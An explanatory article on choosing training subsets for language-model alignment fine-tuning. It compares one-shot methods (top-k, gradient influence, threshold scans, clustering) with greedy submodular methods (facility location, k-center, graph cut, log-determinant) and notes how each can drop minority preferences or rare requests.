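# Greedy and one-shot selection of diverse data for alignment fine-tuning

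## Fine-tuning data and the meaning of greedy and one-shot selection

Data selection for fine-tuning means choosing a training subset from a larger collection of examples. A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. In post-training, developers then adjust its behavior with much smaller collections of model answers and human or machine judgments. *WildTrace* (2026) lists the usual stages of post-training as supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization on pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning. Selection matters most where training uses a fixed dataset that developers can cut down. The full collection is the candidate pool, and the number or share of examples a developer may keep is the budget.

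Examples that do not fit within the budget have no influence on that stage of training. Selection can drop odd requests, uncommon political views, or tastes that one annotator in ten shares, and an average benchmark score may not reflect the loss. Most research on selection has not focused on this problem. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) surveys selection methods for instruction data but excludes bias and fairness, partly because most of the methods do not account for them and existing studies do not evaluate them.

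### Instruction data and preference pairs

An instruction example pairs a request with an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a minimal example, the question "What is the capital of France?" with the answer "The capital of France is Paris." A model that has only been pretrained might continue the question with similar ones about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning on many such examples teaches it to answer instead.

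The training step splits each example into tokens (words or pieces of words) and raises the probability of every answer token given all the text before it. If the answer starts at position $t$, the loss for one example is

$$-\sum_{j \ge t} \log P(x_j \mid x_{<j}).$$

The request provides context, but its tokens do not count toward the training loss. The model therefore learns from the answers, and the mix of requests in the training set determines which kinds of answers those are.

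A preference pair holds a prompt, two responses and a label saying which response somebody preferred. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. One response follows this rule, the other is a pleasant poem that doesn't, and the label marks the first as chosen. Labels are relative, so a chosen response can be wrong as long as it was judged better than the other. Many prompts have no such rule for deciding between responses, so the label records a person's judgment or taste.

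A reward model turns such pairs into a score. It reads a prompt with a response and outputs a single number $r$. The standard Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into a probability that a judge prefers the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

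Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The comparison gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ an implied score,

$$s(y) = \beta \,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr],$$

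which is positive when the model in training gives the response a higher probability than the reference does. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the reference holds the model back. These scores take the place of the reward model's in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the loss for a pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr).$$ Each update makes the chosen response likelier and the rejected one less likely, and it is larger where the model's implied ranking of the two is wrong.

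In their basic form, both approaches give each response a single score that applies to all annotators. Suppose seven annotators in ten prefer response A and three prefer B. The best-fitting score gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all ten preferred A but three clicked the wrong button. A minority preference is therefore hard to tell from error once the labels are pooled. Lambert lists as an open question whether developers treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as a signal.

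### Why developers prune

The most obvious reason to select a subset of the data is to save computation. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that two recent open datasets, Dolci-Instruct-SFT and Dolci-Instruct-DPO, contain 2,152,112 instruction examples and 259,922 preference pairs, respectively. UltraFeedback, an older and widely used preference set, has 61,135 pairs. Teams also train on such data more than once. Lambert reports that for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, the supervised stage alone involved runs at four learning rates, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, or roughly 37,000 processor-hours in total. Developing a recipe can take ten to a hundred times the computation of the final runs, so a smaller dataset saves computation many times over.

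Redundancy is another reason to select data. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) motivates its selection method by noting that examples in large instruction collections overlap substantially in meaning. Lambert estimates that about a million prompts are enough for excellent post-training, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that. But Lambert also judges that large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks, although ten thousand human-written examples were once enough to lead the field. These observations support removing repetition, but they give little reason to expect that a tiny subset will always be enough.

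Preference data can also be noisy. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to score both responses in every pair from five open preference datasets. In four of the five, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. They then built a mixture, UltraMix, by filtering on prompt quality, task type and agreement with the reward model. UltraMix was 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets, and training on it gave better results on key benchmarks.

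Those benchmarks measure knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following, but not whose preferences the filter removed. Djuhera and colleagues plausibly suggest that many of the mismatches come from arbitrary choices or near-identical responses. However, the reward model learned its scores from other preference datasets, so a filter that relies on the score alone cannot distinguish an annotator with unusual but settled tastes from a careless one.

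### From text to vectors

To detect redundancy at scale, a program needs a number for how alike two examples are. The common route is a sentence embedding: a neural network reads a text and outputs a list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with similar meaning get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

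Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The vectors' lengths do not affect it. The threshold for calling two texts "similar" is a convention. *TATA* (2023), a study of stance detection, embedded 100-word passages and required a cosine of at least 0.70 to treat two as being on the same topic; the matches it found averaged about 0.80.

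Texts on the same topic can express different opinions, and this distinction is important for representing minority views. Arguments for and against a higher minimum wage share a subject and most of their vocabulary, so a general-purpose embedding may place them close together. A selector that treats closeness as redundancy may then discard one of them. *STANCY* (2019), a system for classifying whether a text supports or opposes a claim, adds a term to its training loss to push opposing texts apart. The added term suggests, but does not prove, that ordinary embeddings separate opinions poorly.

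A gradient is the other common choice of vector. It lists how much, and in which direction, training on one example would change each of the model's parameters. Two examples whose gradients have a high cosine similarity change the model in similar ways, even if their wording has little in common. Gradients also depend on the answer, so opposite answers to the same question can have very different gradients. Because a full gradient has one entry for each trainable parameter, methods compress it. LESS, a 2024 method, does this. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that it then favors examples whose gradients align with those of a validation set for the target task. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) credits LESS with matching full-dataset performance on 5% of the data. A kind of request that resembles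 nothing in the validation set is unlikely to score high.

### One pool, two ways of choosing

Take a pool of four requests, each with an answer that a judge has scored out of ten, and a budget of two.

| Example | Request | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | How long should I boil an egg? | 9.0 |
| B | How many minutes does a boiled egg need? | 8.8 |
| C | Write a condolence note to a colleague. | 7.0 |
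| D | How can a tenant contest an eviction? | 6.0 |

One-shot selection chooses examples by scores or draws that do not depend on which other examples are chosen. The most common form, top-k selection, keeps the k highest-scoring examples in the pool. Here it keeps A and B, so the model trains on two questions about eggs. A random draw is also one-shot selection, and it would pick both egg questions one time in six.

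Greedy selection takes one example at a time, always choosing the one with the largest marginal gain, which is the amount it adds to the value of the set chosen so far. Computing this gain requires a value for whole sets. Suppose a set's value is the sum of its examples' scores minus 8 times the cosine similarity of each pair in it. Examples A, B, C and D have scores of 9.0, 8.8, 7.0 and 6.0. A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and every other pair has 0.10. Greedy selection picks A first, with a gain of 9.0. B would then add 8.8 − 7.6 = 1.2, C would add 7.0 − 0.8 = 6.2, and D would add 6.0 − 0.8 = 5.2, so the second pick is C.

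The tenant's question, D, is not selected either time. The similarity penalty removed a duplicate but did not help D, because C is just as unlike A and scores higher. If the judge undervalues questions like D, greedy selection with this objective will carry that bias into the selected data.

Not all authors use "greedy" this way. Qin and colleagues apply the word to a rule that takes the highest-scoring examples until the budget runs out, which is top-k selection. When a set's value is the sum of its members' scores, an example's marginal gain equals its own score regardless of what has already been selected, so greedy selection by marginal gain also picks the top k. The two methods can choose different examples only when a set's value depends on how its members relate to each other.

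### Two other meanings of "one-shot"

Some of these papers use "one-shot" to describe when selection happens. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines one-shot coreset selection as picking a coreset, a small subset meant to stand in for the whole dataset, before training begins. Yang and colleagues similarly contrast one-shot scoring, which fixes the scores before training, with methods that recompute them as the model changes. The opposite of one-shot in this sense is reselection, which means choosing a new subset partway through training. A greedy algorithm that runs once, before training, is both one-shot in this sense and greedy by the definition above, so readers cannot infer from "one-shot" in a paper's title that the method ignores overlap between examples.

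"One-shot" also has an older meaning in prompting, where a one-shot prompt contains a single worked example. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) use such prompts to score data in *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models*. Their method, NUGGETS, puts a candidate example before each of 1,000 test tasks and checks whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than it does without the example. The candidate's score is the share of tasks that improve. On Alpaca, a set of 52,002 machine-written instruction examples, 7,525 scored above 0.8. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on those won 32.5% of automated comparisons against an older OpenAI model, compared with 25.4% when trained on the whole set. The scoring takes a lot of computation, with 52,054,002 model runs for Alpaca alone according to *Small Language Model as Data Prospector for Large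 Language Model* (2024).

NUGGETS is one-shot in every sense, because it scores examples with one-shot prompts, finishes selection before training and keeps the highest-scoring examples. Other methods have only some of these properties. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also scores examples by their value as demonstrations in a prompt, but it caps the cosine similarity between selected examples, so whether an example is selected can depend on those already chosen. Removing the cap lowered benchmark results across the study's datasets and models, though they were still better than the results of training on all the data.

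### Diversity, coverage and proportional representation

Papers on selection often aim for a "diverse" or "representative" subset, which can mean at least three different things. A subset is diverse if the chosen examples differ from one another. It has good coverage if every example in the pool is close to a chosen one. It is proportionally representative if each group makes up the same share of the subset as of the pool.

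Diversity, coverage and proportional representation can favor different selections. Suppose six examples lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, and the budget is two. The most diverse choice is 0 and 10, the extremes. The best coverage comes from 1 and 9, which leave no example more than one step away. Neither criterion considers how many examples each cluster holds, but proportional representation does. If the left-hand cluster held 300 examples and the right-hand one 100, proportional representation with a budget of four would take three from the left and one from the right, whereas coverage could be just as good with two from each.

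Zheng and colleagues call a subset an r-cover of the pool if every example in the pool is within distance r of a chosen example, so a smaller r means better coverage. They also measured the average distance to the nearest chosen example on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At a budget of 10%, keeping the hardest images gave a larger average distance than a random draw (0.631 against 0.589), and the resulting classifier was right 34% of the time, compared with 79% for the random draw. These results for image classifiers show that selecting by rank can leave most of a pool poorly covered, but they don't show how often that happens with instruction data.

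Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, tested what happens when the aims of proportional sampling and coverage conflict. They call a proportional sample a "miniature" and compare a coverage sample, which includes something from every part of the population, to Noah's Ark. They trained simple regression models to predict income from 20% samples of California census records. A miniature balanced by age, sex and race predicted almost exactly as well as the full data, with a mean squared error of 0.792 against 0.791. A coverage sample, which favored sparse regions of the data, had a higher overall error of 0.832, but a measure of how far predictions differed between White residents and Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the records, fell from 0.240 to 0.164. The coverage sample also predicted better in 41 of 50 tests on other states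 and Puerto Rico.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that coverage helps a small group only if its members are separated from everyone else in the vector space. They cite work on image summaries in which sampling for geometric diversity did not reliably improve the representation of women and men, because the measure can score pictures of different people as similar. Similarly, in text, if a minority opinion uses the same vocabulary as the majority's and the embedding places the two close together, a majority example already counts as covering the minority opinion.

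## One-shot methods: top scores, thresholds and clusters

The selection methods that need the least compute never compare two candidates with each other. A poor embedding therefore cannot distort their selections, but they can fill the budget with near-copies, such as the two questions about eggs.

### Top-k by a quality score

Quality selection ranks the pool by scores from a reward model or a large language model judge. AlpaGasus, a 2023 method, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate the 52,000 examples in Alpaca and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored above 4.5 out of 5.

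Judges often give many examples similar scores. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering and Ranking*, report that GPT ratings put 39,000 of the Alpaca examples above 4.0. They attribute this to a bias toward text from the judge's own model family, since an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers. With three-quarters of the pool near the top of the scale, small and possibly meaningless score differences determine which examples are kept.

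In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) got finer distinctions by having ChatGPT improve an answer in five successive rewrites and then score all six versions side by side. They did this for 2,000 seed examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the scores. They then compared this scorer with direct ratings on two random pools of 50,000 examples, one from strong datasets and one from weaker ones, using each method to select 6,000 examples from each pool. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers out of ten, models trained on the examples chosen by direct ratings scored 5.61 for the strong pool and 4.44 for the weaker one. The trained scorer's selections gave 5.85 and 5.29, and random draws from the full pools gave 5.84 and 4.93, so direct ratings did worse than random selection.

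The trained scorer did better when it selected from the full pools, reaching 6.19 and 5.67. But on the weaker pool, just keeping the longest answers gave 5.65, so it is hard to tell how much of the score reflects quality rather than length, especially since Ge and colleagues list a bias toward long answers among GPT-4's known biases as a judge.

A scorer also learns the standards of the people who labeled its training data. Ge and colleagues trained a small one on examples that language experts had revised for fluency, accuracy and coherence. It agreed with the experts on 84% of held-out pairs, compared with 63% for GPT-4. These standards are reasonable for editing, but they don't raise an example's score for containing an unusual opinion or a rare kind of request. Top-k selection then applies the same standards to the whole pool. When Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) selected 3,000 Alpaca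 examples by quality alone in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, the requests covered a narrower range of verb and noun combinations than a random sample did.

Selecting the top scores takes one run of the scorer per example, plus a sort that takes almost no time. Scoring can still be too expensive with a commercial judge. Liu, Zeng and colleagues limited direct ratings to 50,000 examples per pool because they could not afford to have ChatGPT rate everything. Ge and colleagues use a scorer with only 550 million parameters, and they report that their whole method costs 11.2% as much as existing ones.

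### Top-k by gradient influence

A quality score has no particular purpose in view. Influence methods ask instead how much training on a candidate would help with a chosen target task, which a few validation examples represent. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start from a single training step. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $z$ a candidate and $v$ a validation example. A plain gradient step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla \ell(z;\theta)$, where $\ell$ is the loss. To a first approximation, the loss on $v$ then changes by

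$$\ell(v;\theta_{\text{new}}) - \ell(v;\theta) \approx -\eta \,\langle \nabla \ell(v;\theta), \nabla \ell(z;\theta) \rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If the two gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 1), the inner product is 3. With a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted fall in loss is 0.03. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the predicted loss rises.

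LESS adapts this formula in three ways. It adds up the effect over several saved copies of the model, because gradients change during training. It replaces the candidate's gradient with $\Gamma$, the update that Adam would make, since Adam is the usual optimizer for language models and rescales each gradient using earlier ones. It also replaces the inner product with cosine similarity. The gradient of an example is an average over the tokens in its answer, and these averages tend to be larger for short answers, so the plain inner product favored short examples and hurt results. The final score is

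$$\text{Inf}(z,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{\eta}_i \,\cos\bigl(\nabla \ell(v;\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z;\theta_i)\bigr),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model after epoch $i$ (one pass through the data) and $\bar{\eta}_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch.

LESS requires saved models before it has chosen the data to train them on, so it starts with a warm-up run of four epochs on a random 5% of the pool. The run uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A random projection then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. LESS scores every candidate against the validation examples and keeps the top 5%.

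For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a pool of 270,000 examples, training on the 5% selected by LESS beat training on a random 5% on all three benchmarks. It beat the full dataset only on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, with 56.2 against 54.0. Xia and colleagues also examined what LESS selected for a Bengali question from that test. Two simpler methods, which matched words or the model's internal representations, returned Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, while LESS returned an English example of the same kind of question answering. This helps on the benchmark, but a developer who wanted to keep Bengali writing in the training data could not rely on LESS's score to do so.

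Xia and colleagues acknowledge that two copies of an example get equally high influence scores, as if the second would help as much as the first. According to *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, this problem grows as the selection budget shrinks, because the top-ranked candidates increasingly share the same gradient directions. Using cosine similarity may not have fully removed the preference for short text. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found that, on all five of their target tasks, subsets chosen with LESS gradients had shorter texts than subsets chosen with embeddings.

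Computing the gradients took Xia and colleagues 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes. The selection itself took less than a minute, so a team can reuse the stored gradients for a new target with little extra computation. Nayak and colleagues reduced the computation further by using models of only 135 million parameters to compute gradients, and the resulting subsets matched or beat random ones for training Llama 2. Subsets chosen with another small model, Pythia-160M, did no better than random ones on several tasks, so a team needs to test a small substitute before relying on it.

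### The "doubly greedy" rule

A target task usually has several validation examples, and a candidate has a different influence on each. LESS averages the validation gradients within each subtask, such as one language in TyDiQA, and scores a candidate by its highest influence on any subtask. Nayak and colleagues apply the same idea to individual target examples and call it "doubly greedy" selection. The budget in this illustration is three.

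| Candidate | Similarity to arithmetic target | Similarity to tenancy target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The rule keeps A, B and C. It takes each candidate's maximum score across targets, then selects the candidates with the highest maximums, which presumably explains the name. Every score in the last column is known before selection begins, and choosing A does not lower the score of B. The rule is therefore top-k selection, and is greedy only in the loose sense that it takes the largest scores first.

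Using the maximum makes sense because a specialized example should not lose points for being irrelevant to other subtasks. But it does not ensure that every target gets an example. Here the tenancy target gets none, because its best match is less similar to it than three arithmetic examples are to their targets. Nayak and colleagues suspect that this happens in practice, because the rule did worse than the alternatives on three of their five tasks.

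Round-robin selection avoids this by cycling through the targets and choosing the closest unused candidate for each. It would choose A, then D, then B. Each target gets a share, but earlier picks only prevent the same item from being chosen twice, so near-copies like A and B can both be selected.

### Neighbor selection with a density correction

A method can discount duplicates without choosing examples one at a time. In *TSDS*, Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas (2024) first divide probability equally among a set of target examples. In the simpler version, each target splits its share evenly among its K nearest candidates, and a candidate's probability is the sum of the shares it receives. One setting controls K, and therefore the balance between closeness to the targets and variety. The method then samples the training data using these probabilities.

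An even split rewards repetition. If 100 of the K neighbors are copies of one text, that text gets 100 times the probability of any other neighbor. The corrected version first estimates how crowded the pool is around each candidate $x$:

$$\rho(x) = \sum_{x'} \max\!\left(1 - \frac{d(x,x')^2}{h^2},\; 0\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two examples and $h$ sets how close they must be to count as neighbors. The sum includes $x$ itself, so an isolated example has a density of 1. Adding two exact copies raises it to 3. Each target then shares out its probability in proportion to $1/\rho$, which gives the three copies one-third of a normal weight each and the text as a whole the weight of a single example.

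These weights depend on the pool and the targets but not on what the program has already drawn, so the method is still one-shot. When Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas duplicated 1% of the candidates up to 1,000 times, their method's results held steady while the baselines dropped by about two points.

Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas sample at random according to the weights, so ten near-copies together have the same chance of selection as one distinct example. Nayak and colleagues instead keep the candidates with the highest weights. Each of the ten copies then ranks below every equally close single example, and if the budget is small, all ten could be left out. The correction also gives only one example's weight to ten people who independently made the same complaint, just as it does to ten copies from a scraping error.

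The selection depends on the target examples, and Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas warn that it can exaggerate any bias in them. Preparing a pool of 150 million examples took 28 hours, and each selection after that took less than an hour. For instruction data, they used LESS-style gradients as vectors, which take additional compute.

### Threshold scans

The threshold scan sits between one-shot and greedy selection. The best-known version is DEITA, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues built on their trained scorers. It multiplies each example's quality score by a similar score for the complexity of the request, and sorts the pool by the result. It then goes down the list, adding each example whose similarity to the nearest one already chosen is below 0.9, until it reaches the budget. The paper calls this number a "distance", but the rule makes sense only if it measures similarity. Qin and colleagues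 state the rule correctly, accepting an example when its distance is above a threshold.

Earlier picks can therefore block an example, which never happens in one-shot selection. But they don't change the order of the list, and the program takes the first example that passes, however little it adds. A greedy method would compare all the remaining examples before choosing one.

The scan guarantees that no two chosen examples are near-duplicates, but not that they cover the pool. It would also cover the pool if it reached the end of the list, because it skips an example only when a close neighbor is already in the set, but it usually fills its budget long before that. DEITA chose 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000. If one example in four near the top were a near-duplicate, the scan would fill its budget after 8,000 examples, without checking the other 292,000. A type of request that always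 scores in the bottom half would never be chosen, even if nothing in the chosen set resembled it.

A stricter limit makes the scan go further down the ranking. Bukharin and colleagues tried a similarity limit of 0.5 and still concluded that the method mostly removes duplicates and may not give a diverse enough subset. (A later section covers their comparison with greedy selection.) A strict limit also makes the scan more likely to treat opposing answers on one topic as duplicates and keep only the higher-scoring one.

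With 6,000 examples selected by DEITA, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for random selection. Selecting by the complexity score alone gave 6.27, so the quality score and the duplicate check together added only about 0.2.

The scan takes more compute than plain top-k selection because it needs embeddings as well as scores. DEITA runs two 7-billion-parameter scorers and a 13-billion-parameter embedding model over the pool. It then compares each example it reaches with up to 6,000 chosen ones, which comes to at most 1.8 billion comparisons if it scans the whole pool. *MIG* (2025) proposes a rival method and reports that it samples much faster than embedding-based selectors because it avoids some of this overhead.

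### Clusters with a fixed number of picks

Clustering addresses coverage more directly by dividing the pool into regions and choosing from each. The usual method, k-means, places k centers among the embeddings, assigns each example to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps. The program then keeps the highest-scoring examples in each cluster. Published versions differ mainly in how many examples they take from each cluster.

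Ge and colleagues divided Alpaca into 161 clusters, setting the number of clusters to the square root of half the pool size. They took the highest-scoring examples overall and then added a few from every cluster. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) picks from each cluster in proportion to its size, so that the top-scoring examples don't all come from a few dense regions. Bukharin and colleagues tested picking the same number of examples from each of 100 clusters.

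Proportional shares can leave small clusters with nothing. With a budget of 1,000 and a pool of 52,000, a cluster of 25 examples is due 0.48 picks, which rounds to zero. Equal shares would include it, but if 100 clusters share a budget of 10,000 equally, a cluster of garbled or cut-off answers also gets 100 places. Bukharin and colleagues give this as one reason why clustering may not work well. A developer could drop clusters with low average scores, but that means relying on the scorer again, and it may also have given low scores to a cluster of unusual but legitimate requests.

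They also object that large, unbalanced instruction pools are hard to cluster. Suppose 30 questions about eviction end up in a cluster of 320 general legal questions, from which the six with the highest scores are picked. All six may come from the other 290, leaving no eviction questions even though the cluster has its full share. Quotas based on known sources or groups avoid this problem, but they need labels.

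Clustering takes little computation. Each round of k-means on Alpaca computes about 8.4 million distances, one from each of the 52,000 examples to each of the 161 centers. Scoring and embedding the pool take most of the computation, as they do for a threshold scan.

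## Greedy methods: how each pick depends on earlier picks

Unlike a threshold scan, which goes down a fixed list, greedy selection ranks the remaining pool again after every pick. Most greedy methods run the same loop:

1. Start with an empty set $S$.
2. For every remaining candidate $x$, compute the marginal gain $\Delta(x \mid S) = f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S)$, where $f$ gives the value of a set.
3. Add the candidate with the largest gain to $S$.
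4. Update the gains and repeat until $S$ reaches the budget.

The function $f$ determines what the loop collects. Most functions in use are submodular, meaning that an example adds less, or no more, as the set grows. If every member of $A$ is also in $B$, and $x$ is in neither, then

$$\Delta(x \mid A) \ge \Delta(x \mid B).$$

With a submodular score, a question about eggs adds less when the set already has one. Submodularity also makes it possible to guarantee how close the greedy loop gets to the best possible set, which the next section covers.

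Gains can also become negative. *Submodlib* (2022), a software library for such functions, includes a version of the loop that stops when the best gain is zero or less. With the graph cut and log-determinant functions below, that version can stop long before it has picked the requested number of examples, so a team that needs exactly 10,000 has to check the stopping rule.

### Facility location

Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses so that customers have one nearby. The pool $V$ plays the customers and the chosen examples play the warehouses:

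$$f(S) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{s \in S} \text{sim}(s, v).$$

Let $b(v)$ be the similarity between $v$ and its nearest chosen example so far. The marginal gain of $x$ is the total improvement across the pool,

$$\Delta(x \mid S) = \sum_{v \in V} \max\bigl(0,\; \text{sim}(x,v) - b(v)\bigr).$$

The four requests from the first section are two egg questions (A and B), a condolence note (C) and a tenant's question (D). A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.10. Before anything is picked, A and B each have a gain of 1 + 0.95 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 2.15, while C and D each have a gain of 1.30. If the greedy method breaks the tie by picking A, the gain of B drops to 0.05, and the gains of C and D drop to 0.90 each.

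Greedy selection picks an egg question first because it represents two examples. In a large pool, this preference for crowded regions can be strong. Suppose 50 similar requests each have a similarity of 0.6 to their nearest chosen example. Adding one that has a similarity of 0.9 to the other 49 gains 0.3 for each of them and 0.4 for itself, a total of 15.1. A lone request with a similarity of 0.1 to everything else gains only 0.9, even though the chosen set represents it much worse.

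QDIT, a method by Bukharin and colleagues, uses facility location with cosine similarities between embeddings of the instructions, without the responses. Two examples that give opposing answers to the same question therefore count as exact duplicates, and only their quality scores can distinguish them.

### k-center selection

k-center selection repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything already chosen:

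$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \notin S} \; \min_{s \in S} d(x, s).$$

The first pick needs a separate rule, such as a random draw. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying aim as covering the full dataset with the smallest possible radius. Adding the farthest example doesn't always shrink the radius most. Suppose examples lie at positions 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on a line, and the program has chosen 0. The rule adds 10, which gives a radius of 5 because the example at 5 is that far from both picks. Adding 6 instead would have given a radius of 4.

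The rule favors isolated examples and ignores how many other examples each one represents. In the example with the 50 similar requests, it would choose the lone request first. It favors rare but legitimate questions and garbled or mislabeled examples equally, because an embedding may place both far from everything else.

### Graph cut

A graph cut objective adds up the relevance of the chosen examples and subtracts their similarity to each other. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* uses the form

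$$f(S) = \sum_{x \in S} \text{Rel}(x) - \lambda \sum_{\substack{x, x' \in S \\ x \ne x'}} w(x,x'), \qquad \Delta(x \mid S) = \text{Rel}(x) - 2\lambda \sum_{x' \in S} w(x, x').$$

Relevance is the candidate's total gradient influence on a set of target examples, computed much as in LESS. The similarity $w$ also compares gradients. The factor of 2 appears because the double sum counts each pair twice. The first section's calculation was a graph cut with the judge's score as relevance and $\lambda = 4$, so it subtracted 8 times the similarity of each pair.

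Graph cut penalizes a candidate by its total similarity to the chosen set, so it can pick an exact copy of an example already in the set. Suppose the set has 100 examples. One candidate is a copy of one of them, with a similarity of 1 to that example and 0.1 to the other 99, for a total of 10.9. Another has a similarity of 0.2 to all 100, for a total of 20. If both are equally relevant, graph cut ranks the copy higher. Facility location and k-center selection would give the copy a gain of zero.

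The penalty also needs vectors that produce meaningful similarities. The gradient version performed worse with full gradients than with compressed ones. The paper on that version attributes this to cosine similarities between very high-dimensional vectors clustering near zero, which almost eliminates the penalty and turns the method into top-k selection by relevance.

### The log-determinant

A determinantal point process is a probability model that gives higher probability to subsets of dissimilar examples. Its kernel $L$ is a matrix of pairwise similarities. The probability of a subset $S$ is proportional to the determinant of $L_S$, the rows and columns of $L$ for the examples in $S$. This determinant is the squared volume spanned by the examples' vectors. Greedy selection uses the logarithm of the determinant, $f(S) = \log \det(L_S)$, as its objective.

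Computing a new determinant for every candidate would be slow. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, showed how to update the gains instead. For each candidate $i$, the program stores a number $d_i^2$, which starts at $L_{ii}$, and a list $c_i$, which starts empty. After it adds example $j$, it computes

$$e_i = \frac{L_{ji} - \langle c_j, c_i \rangle}{d_j}, \qquad d_i^2 \leftarrow d_i^2 - e_i^2,$$

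and appends $e_i$ to the list $c_i$. The marginal gain is $\log d_i^2$. In words, $d_i$ is the length of the part of the candidate's vector that the chosen vectors can't reproduce. After A, the second egg question has $d^2 = 1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$ and a gain of −2.33. C and D have $d^2 = 0.99$ and a gain of −0.01. All the gains are negative, so the loop picks the least negative one.

The log-determinant can detect redundancy that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose the set already holds the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A candidate at (0.71, 0.71) is not very close to either, with a cosine of 0.71 to each, but adding it reduces the volume to zero because it is a combination of the two. For the same reason, with plain inner products of 768-entry vectors, every set of more than 768 examples has zero volume. Wang and colleagues avoid this limit with the kernel $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2)$,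 where a larger $\gamma$ means that only close neighbors count as similar.

Chen and colleagues point out another problem with plain cosines: two opposite vectors span no volume, just like two identical ones. A cosine of −0.9 leaves $d^2 = 0.19$, the same as +0.9. If the vectors are gradients, the selector could treat opposing answers to a question as duplicates. Chen and colleagues replace each cosine with $(1 + \cos)/2$, which turns −0.9 into 0.05. The distance-based kernel also avoids the problem.

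### How quality scores enter

Facility location, k-center selection and the plain log-determinant all ignore whether an answer is any good. Bukharin and colleagues add quality as a weighted sum:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\Delta(x \mid S) + \alpha\, q(x).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives top-k selection by quality, and $\alpha = 0$ gives pure facility location. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.7 for four of the five pools and 0.9 for the other.

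These weights don't carry over to another program unless it scales the two terms in the same way. In the four-request pool, with scores out of ten, any $\alpha$ above about 0.32 makes the second egg question rank above the condolence note. The facility location gain is a sum over the whole pool, so in a pool of 52,000 an early pick can have a gain in the thousands, and a score out of ten would barely matter at the same $\alpha$.

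The balance also shifts during a run. Facility location gains shrink as the set fills up while quality scores stay the same, so later picks depend more on the scorer. In graph cut, the penalty keeps accumulating while relevance stays fixed, so later picks depend more on the penalty. A weight tuned for 1,000 examples may therefore give a different balance at 10,000.

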